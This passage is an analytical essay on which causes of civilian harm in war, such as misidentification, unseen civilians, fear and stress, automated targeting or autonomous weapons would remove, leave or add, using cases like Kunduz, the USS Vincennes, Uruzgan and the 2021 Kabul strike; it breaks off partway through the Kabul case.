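# Which causes of civilian harm in war automation would remove, leave in place or add

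## How mistaken attacks are investigated and their causes sorted

Civilian harm is death, injury or damage that military operations cause to civilians. Commanders sometimes foresee it and accept it in order to hit an important target. More often, in the cases analysts have reconstructed, nobody intended it. Soldiers attacked civilians they mistook for fighters, or hit a real target and killed people nearby whom they had not seen. Governments tend to call these events tragic mistakes. Over the past two decades, the US military, researchers working for it and a few journalists have examined thousands of them and repeatedly found the same faults.

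Armed forces are adopting software that helps choose targets, and some weapons can already attack without a further human decision. Critics fear that machines will fail to tell civilians from fighters. Defenders answer that people already fail at this, and that a machine with no fear and a better memory might fail less. A machine can prevent a mistake only if it does the job that somebody got wrong, so whether automation would reduce civilian harm depends heavily on what went wrong in real attacks, and how often.

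### The steps of an attack

The US military's own files make it possible to trace an air strike from start to finish. For *"Mistakes" in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) reviewed more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Khan, a reporter, had sued the Pentagon to get them.

An attack begins when intelligence reports, intercepted messages or drone video draw attention to a possible target, which may be a place, a vehicle or a person. Analysts then have to identify what they are looking at. In March 2016 they mistook a compound in a residential part of West Mosul for a chemical weapons plant.

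Staff also check the site against records, especially the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools and other sites that forces must not attack. A site can come off the list if the military concludes that only the enemy uses it. The military concluded this about a building in Tabqa, Syria, which it bombed in March 2017. It based that conclusion on a single report, almost six months old, that an ISIS security chief had frequented the building.

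Planners next make a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of civilian casualties from the attack. They can lower it by choosing a smaller weapon or a different hour. Drone video had shown ten children playing near the Mosul compound. The planners took them for passers-by and judged that bombing at night would keep them safe.

Someone must then approve the attack. Under the rules at the time, a strike forecast to kill more than a set number of people needed approval from a higher authority. At the meeting to validate the Mosul target, one participant objected because she thought children lived in or near the compound, based on local customs about where they may play, but the strike went ahead.

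Assessment comes last and has two separate parts. Crews film the impact to learn whether the weapon worked as intended. An inquiry into civilian deaths usually starts only after somebody alleges them. In the Mosul case, photographs of dead children appeared online, and the coalition matched them to the strike and accepted that ten children had died. The *New York Times* later visited the site and counted 21 civilian dead.

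Many attacks skip part of this sequence. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) point out in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that when a target appears suddenly, forces shorten the process and often do without formal planning and approval. They wrote the report for CNA, a nonprofit research organisation that runs the US Navy's federally funded analysis centre.

Automation can enter the sequence at different points. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people, who still approve the attack and carry it out. It takes over much of the finding and identifying, and it can do part of the record-checking and estimating. Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme, began in 2017 as a way to process more drone video than analysts could watch.

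An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks each target without further human action. People choose the area, the period and the kind of target beforehand, so any check of records or forecast of casualties has to cover everything the weapon might encounter. Even with an older automatic system, human approval can amount to very little. In April 2003, a US Patriot air-defence system in Iraq mistook a Navy jet for a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode, and seconds later the system fired on its own, killing the pilot (CNA, 2018).

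The same CNA report argues that human control does more good early in the process than at the moment of firing. From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan made some decisions during planning instead of under pressure, for instance by studying normal civilian activity in an area. Civilian casualties from its operations fell, but several other changes came in at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to this one.

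### Two kinds of misidentification, three of collateral damage

CNA first studied friendly fire, which had caused a large share of US casualties in the 1991 Gulf War. Its analysts learnt to reconstruct these incidents from investigation reports, combat systems' digital records and press accounts. They later applied the method to civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, then in Syria, Somalia and Yemen. By 2022 they had analysed about 2,000 incidents, which Lewis and Ilachinski summarised in a single scheme.

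It divides cases by whether the target was what the attackers thought it was. If they attacked civilians in the mistaken belief that they were a valid military target, the case is a misidentification. One cause is misperception, in which the attackers interpret civilians' appearance or behaviour as hostile, as when a driver doesn't notice a warning and keeps moving towards a checkpoint. The other is misassociation, in which correct information about a real target is attached to the wrong person, vehicle or place. For example, a drone crew following a fighter's car may start following a civilian's without noticing, or one unit may hand a target over to another that looks at a different building.

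Where the target was genuine, harm to civilians near it is collateral damage, and this has three forms:

- Commanders foresaw the harm and accepted it.
- They did not know that civilians were there. A family may have stayed indoors, out of sight of the cameras, or people may have arrived after the estimate. The latter include transient civilians, who move into the target area around the time of the attack.
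- The weapon had effects that nobody expected. It missed, or damaged the house next door, or set off explosives stored at the target.

Voss (2025) makes almost the same division in the article *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law).

Using this scheme, CNA found that in about half the cases it analyzed from Afghanistan, the target itself was civilian. More accurate bombs would not prevent such deaths, because the attacker is aiming at the civilians. US commanders had assumed that civilians died because they were close to real targets. The finding explained why the number of incidents kept rising between 2006 and 2008, even though commanders had introduced measures to protect civilians.

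"About half" is a rough figure. Lewis and Ilachinski apply it to incidents, while CNA's 2018 report applies it to casualties, and the two shares can differ because one attack can kill dozens. The figure also does not carry over to other wars. In the Pentagon files from Iraq and Syria, misidentification played a part in only 4 percent of the cases that the military accepted as credible. At the casualty sites that *New York Times* reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent. Some of the gap between these figures and the Afghan one may be real, because troops in Afghanistan often fired in self-defence at people who seemed to threaten them. Some of it probably comes from who investigated, since a crew that believes it has killed fighters has no reason to report dead civilians.

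*Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, a short 2023 CNA paper by Lewis and Ilachinski, divides a collection of over 2,000 cases more finely, into 12 pathways to harm. It states that every incident involved at least one of the 12 and that AI could at least partly mitigate all of them. But partial mitigation may be only a small reduction. Lewis and Ilachinski also relied mainly on their own judgement of what was plausible when they matched AI applications to causes, although they mention Australian field experiments with software that recognises protective symbols such as the red cross.

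### Five kinds of failure

CNA's mechanisms describe how an attack came to hit civilians but not the underlying cause, and whether a machine would have helped depends on that cause. The same misidentification can start with a frightened soldier, a blurred picture, a message that never arrived or a wrong grid reference.

*Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) partly explains why these mistakes happen. It identifies four types of failure: breakdowns in communication and command, poor knowledge of where civilians are and how they live, bias and false assumptions, and neglect of available ways to reduce harm. These categories suit a military looking for reforms, but for judging automation it makes more sense to sort failures by the function that failed, since machines take over functions. Sorting them this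 way gives five kinds of failure.

An emotional failure is a decision distorted by fear, anger or stress. A perceptual failure occurs when people do not see the civilians or mistake them for fighters, often because they expected fighters. A communication failure occurs when somebody has a fact that would stop the attack, but it reaches the person deciding garbled or not at all. A data-entry failure is a wrong, outdated or missing entry in a set of coordinates, a target file or a no-strike list. An institutional failure lies in the force's rules, staffing and equipment, or in its habit of not learning, so that civilians die even though people do their jobs as the organisation designed them.

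| CNA mechanism | Failures that can lie behind it |
|---|---|
| Misperception | Emotional (fear makes a gesture look like a threat); perceptual (ordinary behaviour looks hostile); communication (an analyst's doubt never reaches the commander); institutional (the warning procedure at a checkpoint does not work) |
| Misassociation | Perceptual (nobody notices that the vehicle has changed); communication (two crews mean different buildings); data-entry (the coordinates are wrong) |
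| Accepted harm | Not a mistake in itself; institutional where rules or munitions policy allowed avoidable deaths |
| Unanticipated presence | Perceptual (people are indoors or arrive late); communication (a warning goes astray); data-entry (the estimate or the no-strike list is out of date); institutional (too few drones to watch for long enough) |
| Unanticipated effects | Data-entry (the file does not mention stored explosives); institutional (planners pick an unsuitable weapon to keep the estimate low) |

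CNA's categories only partly match the five kinds of cause. CNA has no category for emotion, so its figures can't be used to count the attacks that began in panic or anger. A bomb's guidance failure is a technical fault that fits none of the five kinds, and software that picks targets would not fix it.

### When automation removes a cause

A cause counts as removed only if automating the function involved, with all else the same, would have prevented the harm. "All else" includes the cameras and the files, so if an analyst had one minute of video, the program gets the same minute. The test is for a machine that does its job properly. Any errors the machine makes are new causes and need to be counted separately.

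This is harder to apply when an attack results from several failures, and Lewis and colleagues found that it usually does. They use an image from accident research in which each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in the slices line up.

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship destroyed a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The coordinates the crew received led to an open field. The intended target was a T-shaped building, and the crew found another T-shaped building, the hospital, 400 metres away. MSF had sent US forces the hospital's location three days earlier. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but headquarters kept the list and did not send it to aircraft over the data links. The crew also saw armed men, who were the hospital's guards, and took them as further evidence that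 the building was the target.

An onboard program could not have checked aim points against the no-strike list, because the aircraft did not have the list. Automating the transfer of the list to the aircraft might have been enough to save the hospital, as might a clearer exchange with the controller on the ground or a crew less willing to settle for the nearest match. If each of these three changes would have been enough, all three pass the test, but together they still save only one hospital. Adding up removed causes across many incidents therefore exaggerates what automation would achieve.

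In other cases, automating one function could reduce the harm without preventing all of it, and such cases should be counted as reductions. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, a US drone crew killed ten civilians, including an aid worker whom analysts had mistaken for an ISIS bomber. Members of his family, including children, were approaching his car as the missile came in. Lewis and Ilachinski see two mechanisms here, misidentification and the presence of transient civilians. An alarm about people approaching the car might have delayed the strike and spared the children, but it would not have shown that the driver was a civilian. Correct identification would have saved all ten.

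### From causes to casualties

A list of removed causes does not give the number of lives saved. For that, one needs to know how often each cause operates, how many people it hurts each time and how many attacks there are:

H = N × Σ(r_k × s_k)

H is the number of civilians killed or injured, and N is the number of attacks. For each cause k, r_k is the share of all attacks that harm civilians through that cause, and s_k is the average number of casualties in such an attack. Σ means adding up the products for all causes. Each harmful attack must be counted only once, so an attack with several causes needs an entry for that combination. The shares r_k then add up to the harm rate, which is the share of all attacks that harm civilians.

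The Pentagon files show that a frequent cause of civilian harm can account for relatively few casualties. According to figures Hathaway and Khan cite, more than half of the credible cases involved someone who entered the target area after the weapon was released and before it hit. Those cases accounted for 10 percent of the casualties that the military acknowledged, so on average each caused at most a ninth as many casualties as each of the other cases. A perfect alarm for late arrivals could have prevented over half of the incidents but only about a tenth of the deaths and injuries. Secondary explosions accounted for nearly a third of acknowledged casualties.

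The counting rule matters in these figures because the causes overlap. At the sites that reporters visited, failure to detect civilians accounted for nearly three-quarters of the casualties and secondary explosions for half. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some casualties were counted under both causes.

Automation can change every term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force makes 1,000 attacks. Two percent are misidentifications that cause four casualties each, and another two percent cause collateral damage with three casualties each. That averages 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14 casualties per attack, so H is 140. Software that halves the misidentifications lowers H to 100. If it also finds targets faster, and the force makes 1,400 attacks as a result, H returns to 140, even though the average attack causes fewer casualties than before. If the software also introduces its own errors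 in half a percent of attacks, with four casualties each, H rises to 168.

CNA proposed in 2018 that states compare the rates at which autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people. That comparison would be well worth making, but it would capture only part of r_k and would miss s_k and N, so a weapon could have the lower rate while civilian deaths rose.

### What published investigations leave out

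Real numbers for the formula are scarce, partly because few inquiries look for causes. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, distinguish assessments, which establish what happened, from investigations, which can explain why. Just under 12 percent of the credible incidents in Hathaway and Khan's files led to a full investigation. Investigations vary widely in detail, and interviewees told McNerney and colleagues that even the people involved in an incident often never saw the result.

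Investigators also rarely visit the scene of a strike. Hathaway and Khan found only one such visit by US officials in all of their records, after a bombing in Mosul in March 2017 killed more than 100 civilians. In one other case officials interviewed survivors or witnesses. Otherwise they relied almost entirely on video, often seconds or minutes long, that crews had shot to see whether the bomb had worked. Reporters who visited the sites counted nearly twice as many casualties as the coalition had accepted. Outside sources supplied 58 percent of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified for 2015 to 2017.

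This affects the recorded causes as well as the totals. The video shows a man who walks into view, but not a family under a collapsed roof or a mistake about identity that the crew never suspected. Official files therefore probably overstate the share of late arrivals and understate misidentification, which would help explain the jump from 4 to 17 percent.

Secrecy also limits the record. Khan had to sue to get the assessments, and censors had blacked out parts of them. Hathaway and Khan write that a Dutch air strike on Hawija, Iraq, killed as many as 70 civilians in 2015, and that the findings of an investigation into it stayed unpublished because the Dutch defence minister worked to suppress them. Published figures differ even for well-known cases. For a helicopter attack on a convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010, CNA's 2018 report gives 23 civilian casualties, while Lewis and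 colleagues, also writing for CNA, give 27 dead and 12 wounded.

Most of the evidence also comes from the United States and from one type of war. Lewis and colleagues caution that their data come mainly from US and allied operations against insurgents and terrorist groups, and that a war between large armies would bring risks these cases do not capture. Few other states could fill the gap. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis note in *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, that states have not yet widely adopted systematic tracking of civilian harm. Forces that do not track this harm may well make different mistakes, or the same mistakes in different proportions.

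Casualty files record the errors that people made but hardly any of those they caught in time, which favours machines in a comparison with people. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew that saw two figures digging in a road and believed they might be planting a bomb. Nothing forced the crew to fire at once, so it moved to get a better angle and saw that the figures were children. Nobody died, so a count of civilian casualties would not include the case. A machine that took over the crew's job would have to catch such errors too.

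## Fear, anger and stress

A soldier who fears for his life may shoot too early, and one who has just lost a friend may want revenge. A machine does not fear death or seek revenge. The best-known argument that automation could protect civilians starts from this difference. It comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose work the US Army partly funded.

### Arkin's argument

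Arkin set out the argument in 2010 in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He expects robots to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though not to behave perfectly, and he thinks soldiers have a poor record of obeying them.

Three of Arkin's six reasons for thinking that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers in war concern emotion and stress. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain, even at the risk of being destroyed. Designers can leave out anger and frustration. They can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin's remaining reasons are better sensors, faster processing of information from many sources, and the chance that robots working beside soldiers would record and report their crimes.

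Arkin later narrowed the claim in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013). He wrote that such machines would not come soon or easily, that his laboratory had only a prototype tested in simulation, and that he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He had in mind narrow, well-defined tasks in wars between states, and ruled out early use in counterinsurgency. This is a problem for his argument, because his main evidence about how soldiers behave comes from a counterinsurgency.

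### What the Army's survey measured

In the late summer of 2006, the fourth Mental Health Advisory Team that the US Army sent to Iraq (MHAT IV) anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. Commanders had asked the team to study how troops treated civilians, which no earlier team had done. According to an Army press release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben 2007), about 10 percent of the troops admitted needlessly damaging Iraqi property or hitting or kicking a non-combatant. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. The same was true of soldiers who had seen heavy combat or who screened positive for a mental health problem.

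Arkin also quotes the answers about attitudes. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Seventeen percent of all respondents thought troops should treat every non-combatant as an insurgent. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

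These figures are bad, but they don't measure killing. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) explains that the questions about soldiers' own conduct covered insults, property and blows, to encourage honest answers. A soldier who kicks a man during a house search may be more likely to shoot someone wrongly, but the survey can't show this. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which every man who had been in heavy combat had seen an atrocity or had committed or abetted the murder of a non-combatant. He calls the figures staggering, but they count witnesses together with killers, and many soldiers can witness a single massacre.

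Heavy fighting may cause both anger and misconduct, so it is also unclear how much of the misconduct anger explains. Warner and colleagues surveyed 421 soldiers from one brigade in Iraq in 2008 and compared several possible predictors of mistreatment. Only exposure to combat clearly mattered after they adjusted for the others. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences multiplied the odds of mistreatment by 1.07, so ten points roughly doubled them. Post-traumatic stress disorder made no difference once they adjusted for combat. They did not measure anger separately, though they mention veterans' accounts of uncontrollable rage after the death of a close comrade.

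The same brigade had just gone through a training session of 60 to 90 minutes, in which officers and sergeants discussed film clips with their own men, including a scene from *Platoon* in which soldiers attack villagers. The share of surveyed soldiers who admitted to needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6 percent before the training to 5 percent three months after it. The share who said they would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent person rose from 42 to 64 percent. Warner and colleagues had no control group, and the soldiers may have repeated the answers their commanders had taught them. Still, if even half of the improvement was real, comparing robots with untrained soldiers overstates the robots' advantage.

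### Fear at the checkpoint

At a checkpoint, a soldier may have a few seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a family or a bomb. US troops in Iraq used a procedure called escalation of force, in which they gave the driver increasingly strong warnings before firing at the car. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Larry Lewis of CNA wrote for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a division of the US Joint Staff, reports that such incidents at checkpoints and around convoys caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. That was eight times the worst figure for a similar period in Afghanistan, though differences in traffic and roads explain part of the gap. In one case in Iraq, soldiers fired on a car carrying Giuliana Sgrena, an Italian journalist, and the men who had just freed her from kidnappers.

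Some simple arithmetic shows why Arkin's point about self-protection has force here. Let p be the probability that the driver is a bomber, S the harm done if a bomber gets through, and C the harm done by shooting an innocent driver. Holding fire carries an expected harm of p × S, and firing carries (1 − p) × C. Firing is the less harmful choice only if

p > C / (C + S)

If a force gives equal weight to losing a soldier and killing an innocent driver, it should fire once it is more than 50 percent sure that the driver is an attacker. If a robot is at the checkpoint instead, with nobody near it, and losing the robot counts one-ninth as much as killing an innocent driver, the threshold rises to 90 percent. These weights are invented, but the threshold rises whenever losing the robot counts less than losing a soldier. A frightened soldier is also likely to overestimate the chance that a driver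 is an attacker, and fear would not cause a robot to make that error.

But S includes everyone the bomb would hit. Checkpoints usually protect something, and if a barracks or a market is behind the robot, S is nearly as large as before and the robot has much less reason to wait. Moreover, the benefit comes from moving soldiers out of danger, which does not require an autonomous weapon. A soldier who watched the road by camera from a bunker and worked a remote barrier would have most of the same freedom to wait. Safety does not guarantee restraint either. Drone crews are in no danger from the people they watch and still kill civilians, often because they see what they expect to see.

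US troops in Iraq reduced civilian harm without automation by changing their practices in mid-2005. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis calls the effort "widely seen as successful" but gives no figure for the reduction. Some harm continued, and commanders later complained that they lacked non-lethal equipment and the training to use it. Warning tools such as pen flares and laser dazzlers, which shine a bright light at a driver, had helped elsewhere when troops had them.

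In Afghanistan, commanders pressed troops to wait before firing when they could, and civilian casualties fell after 2009 with no apparent rise in casualties among the international forces. If that is right, at least some of the earlier shooting did not make the soldiers safer, and better orders and training could prevent such shooting.

Fear for oneself is the emotional cause of civilian harm that automation would most plausibly remove. It affects aircrews as well as soldiers on the ground. On 1 July 2002, the crew of a US AC-130 gunship over Deh Rawud in Afghanistan saw fire from the ground and attacked in self-defence, hitting what turned out to be a wedding party. An unmanned aircraft could have stayed and watched for longer without risking a crew.

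### Stress on the USS Vincennes

Stress can also change what people believe they see. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar, recorded on tape the airliner's path and the operators' actions at their consoles. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with the crew's testimony.

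The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. A petty officer queried the plane's transponder, which sends an identifying code, and received a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left his equipment set to the area around the airfield for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced that the plane was an F-14, although the ship's Aegis system recorded only the civilian code.

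Then the crew missed two chances to correct the error. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable but did not find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. An officer called out that the plane might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. Around the same time, one of the ship's guns jammed, and the captain turned the ship so sharply to aim another gun that loose equipment flew across the room.

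The plane was climbing, but when it was about 15 nautical miles away, the sailor coordinating tactical information began to report that it was descending. By the end he was shouting. His own console should have shown him that the plane was climbing, and it had reached 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. The officer who advised the captain on air defence had the same information in front of him, but he passed on the report without looking. The captain had known of a possible threat for less than four minutes when he decided to fire.

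Because the tapes and the testimony disagreed so badly, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They attributed the disagreement to scenario fulfilment, meaning that once the sailor was certain he was tracking an F-14 on an attack run, he unconsciously made the data fit. Arkin cites this case. The diagnosis is plausible but not certain, since they arrived after the formal hearings had closed. Fogarty also thought it entirely possible that the sailor had read out the range and others had taken it for the altitude, or that he had confused the two numbers on his screen.

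The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was not in the gun battle. Members of its crew saw the plane climbing, and two of them thought it was carrying pilgrims. The frigate's captain judged the plane no threat to his ship. That supports the stress explanation, although it was easier for the crew to stay calm because the plane was not flying towards them.

Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired on the airliner if he had relied on Aegis alone. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, wrote that the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report had been decisive. He thought the captain had to treat the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 label, because it was unidentified, had left a partly military airfield, was flying straight at the ship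 and did not answer warnings.

If Crowe was right about the rules, a machine that followed them would have read the altitude correctly and fired anyway. Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. The captain had also told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the plane turned away, but he waited until it was about 10 nautical miles off. An automatic system set to fire at 20 would have fired sooner. Automation would have prevented the mistaken belief that the plane was descending, but might not have saved anyone on board. A much smaller change could also have exposed that mistake. The ship's large screens did not display current altitude, and Fogarty recommended making that possible.

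### Revenge, and killing on purpose

On 19 November 2005 a roadside bomb in Haditha, Iraq, killed a US Marine. Members of his squad then killed 24 Iraqi civilians, including women and children. They shot five men beside a car and the rest in and around nearby houses. The Marine Corps at first announced that the bomb had killed 15 civilians. No Marine went to prison for the killings, though the squad leader, Frank Wuterich, pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty and admitted that he had told his men to shoot first and ask questions later.

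Revenge is the obvious explanation, and it fits MHAT IV's finding that troops who had lost a team member committed more violations. Fear may also have played a part, since the Marines said they had believed they were under attack from the houses. A robot would have felt neither, but it would still have needed orders, and Wuterich's instruction would be as dangerous in a program as it was in a squad. Anger could still lead an automated force to harm civilians, but only the anger of the people who set its targets and rules of fire.

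The killings reported by Australia's Brereton inquiry are harder to attribute to fear, anger or stress. In November 2020 Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general, reported credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan, in incidents involving 25 soldiers. These findings were not convictions. He said none of the killings was a doubtful decision made in the heat of battle. He described patrol commanders who made junior soldiers shoot a prisoner to get their first kill, and soldiers who placed weapons beside bodies to make the dead look like fighters. These men were apparently neither panicking nor retaliating. An unmanned patrol would have had no junior soldiers to initiate, but a commander who wanted prisoners dead could still use a machine to kill them.

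In much larger campaigns of killing, the soldier's state of mind may hardly matter. Arkin cites a list of motives for killing civilians from Hugo Slim's book *Killing Civilians*, which includes revenge and the lust for power, but also genocide, punishment of a population, strategic advantage, looting and the wish to eliminate people who might fight later. Arkin replies that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. That is true, but it gives civilians little protection, because most of these motives are aims that a government or commander can pursue using weapons that have no motives of their own.

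The same difficulty arises in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, where Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, argues that autonomous weapons act without the rage, revenge and hatred of people who kill innocents on purpose. He names Russia and Hamas as forces that target civilians. But those who ordered such attacks would also choose the targets of any autonomous weapons they had, and built-in restraints would protect civilians only if those forces chose to install them.

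### Mercy and refusal

Emotions also stop people from killing. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that compassion is one of the main protections civilians have, and that a dictator with robots would no longer need to worry that his troops might refuse to fire on a crowd. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson acted without orders when he landed between US soldiers and a group of villagers and got the villagers out.

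As evidence against soldiers, Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 percent of the American infantrymen he interviewed after combat in the Second World War had fired at the enemy. Arkin treats this as a lack of offensive spirit, but it could equally be a reluctance to kill, which would count in soldiers' favour. Historians have since questioned whether Marshall collected the data he described, so the claim is weak evidence for either interpretation.

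There are better figures for the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied. Before the training, 34 of 397 soldiers said they had witnessed a comrade brutalising or mistreating a non-combatant, and 20 said they had stopped a comrade from mistreating one. The two groups need not overlap, because a soldier who steps in early may prevent the abuse he would otherwise have witnessed. Even so, intervention was fairly common compared with the abuse that soldiers admitted seeing. However, most of the 397 did not agree that they would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent person.

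Arkin's reply to people who call war an inherently human endeavour is that atrocities are inherently human too. He thinks a robot can follow the laws of war better than people do, even without a person's full moral faculties. To address the worry about obedience, he would build refusal into the machine so that it can act only within fixed ethical limits, though he admits that armed forces may not want weapons with a right to refuse orders. His laboratory has also designed an "ethical adaptor" that imitates guilt by cutting back the robot's use of weapons after it causes more harm than expected. So even Arkin seems to accept that some emotions are useful.

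This reply deals with unlawful orders better than with mercy. Mercy matters most when the law allows a soldier to shoot and he doesn't, perhaps because the person with the rifle looks about twelve. A machine that follows the law exactly has no reason to hesitate. If the person turns out to be a shepherd, the soldier's hesitation has saved a civilian he could lawfully have killed by mistake. Designers could set stricter rules than the law requires, but they would have to foresee the situation and get their superiors to agree.

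Arkin's proposal that robots should watch their human comrades is more persuasive. He repeated it a decade later in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020). Few soldiers would report a killing, so an independent record could be valuable, and it would make it harder to plant a weapon on a body. But a camera can make that record without an armed robot, and somebody in authority still has to look at it and act on it.

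### How much of the harm is emotional

CNA's cases don't show what percentage of civilian harm comes from fear, anger and stress, but the type of operation is a rough guide. During the counterinsurgency in Iraq, according to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, escalation-of-force incidents were the main cause of civilian casualties, and fear probably contributed to many of them. Recorded cruelty harmed fewer people, with 63 deaths in Haditha and the Brereton cases together, while escalation-of-force incidents killed or injured more than 500 people in six months. This comparison undercounts cruelty to the extent that murderers hide their crimes, as the first official account of Haditha shows.

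Planned air strikes are different because staff prepare them in advance, usually far from danger, and seldom have reason to panic. Human Rights Watch judged that planned US attacks in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were relatively effective at limiting civilian casualties. Its main concern was hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders in cities, where crews were short of time but not necessarily afraid. Automating the aircraft would change little when ground troops call in a strike while under fire, because the frightened people are the ones requesting it.

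The priorities of people who study these incidents also suggest that emotion is not a frequent cause. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest starting with four uses of AI: warning when civilians enter the target area, comparing new images with those used for the casualty estimate, detecting when one vehicle has been mistaken for another, and recognising protective symbols. All four address things people fail to notice. Lewis and Ilachinski had no category for emotion, which may have made it easier to overlook, but they would presumably have noticed if panic kept turning up. Of five ways to reduce risks to civilians that Deptula quotes from an international meeting in Geneva, only one, reducing the need for immediate fire in self-defence, has much to do with fear.

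A machine's lack of fear would probably have made little difference to civilian harm in the air war against ISIS. The planners who mistook the children at the Mosul compound for passers-by were in no danger from them, and nothing in the published account suggests that the planners were angry.

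## Mistaking civilians for fighters, or not seeing them

The Mosul planners saw the children near the compound but misunderstood what they saw. In many other attacks, nobody noticed the civilians. Software can help more when people overlook civilians whom a camera has recorded than when they watch civilians for hours and mistake them for fighters.

Mistaking civilians for fighters and failing to detect them both kill many people. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, reports that misidentification was a major factor in only 17 percent of the incidents at the sites *New York Times* reporters visited in Iraq and Syria, but was behind almost a third of the casualties there. Failure to detect civilians was a factor in 37 percent of the incidents and most of the casualties.

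### The convoy in Uruzgan

On the morning of 21 February 2010, the crew of a US Predator drone watched three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, for a Special Forces team on the ground. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians, but the team's commander thought they held insurgents trying to outflank his men. He waited several hours before helicopters attacked, killing up to 23 people and wounding 12. The helicopter crews stopped after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were in the convoy. Video from the drone also showed women and children, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*.

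*Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the drone crew's conversation in detail and shows how their language changed. At first they called the people in the vehicles "individuals", "passengers" and "guys", though they already suspected them of hiding weapons from the drone. At 5:34 the pilot and the camera operator both thought they saw a man with a rifle, and analysts watching the same video sent a message about a possible weapon. From then on the crew routinely said "MAMs", for military-age males, a term that covers any man who looks old enough to fight, whether he is a farmer or an insurgent. Because the crew suspected that weapons were hidden, they could not clear the passengers by seeing no rifle, yet any rifle they did see added to the suspicion, even though many Afghan civilians owned guns.

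Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, describes how the Americans also dismissed signs of possible women and children and interpreted the vehicles' movements as "flanking", and so as evidence of hostile intent. Someone had seen two children among the vehicles before the strike, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the US Army, concluded that the drone crew had ignored or played down anything that didn't suggest an attacking force. He called the crew's reports "inaccurate and unprofessional" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, 2010).

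According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), McHale also found that the ground commander had not clearly understood who was in the vehicles, where they were, which way they were heading or what they were likely to do. Tracking software could have continuously supplied their location and direction, and the commander could have used a map of their route to test his idea that they were making a flanking manoeuvre. The software would not have identified the passengers, and any forecast of what they would do next depended heavily on who they were.

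### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 began with a warning that was probably sound. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at the airport. General Frank McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, later told a press briefing that US commanders had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks in 36 hours, with repeated mentions of a white Toyota Corolla (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Other intelligence pointed to a compound that ISIS planners were using, so up to six Reaper drones watched it.

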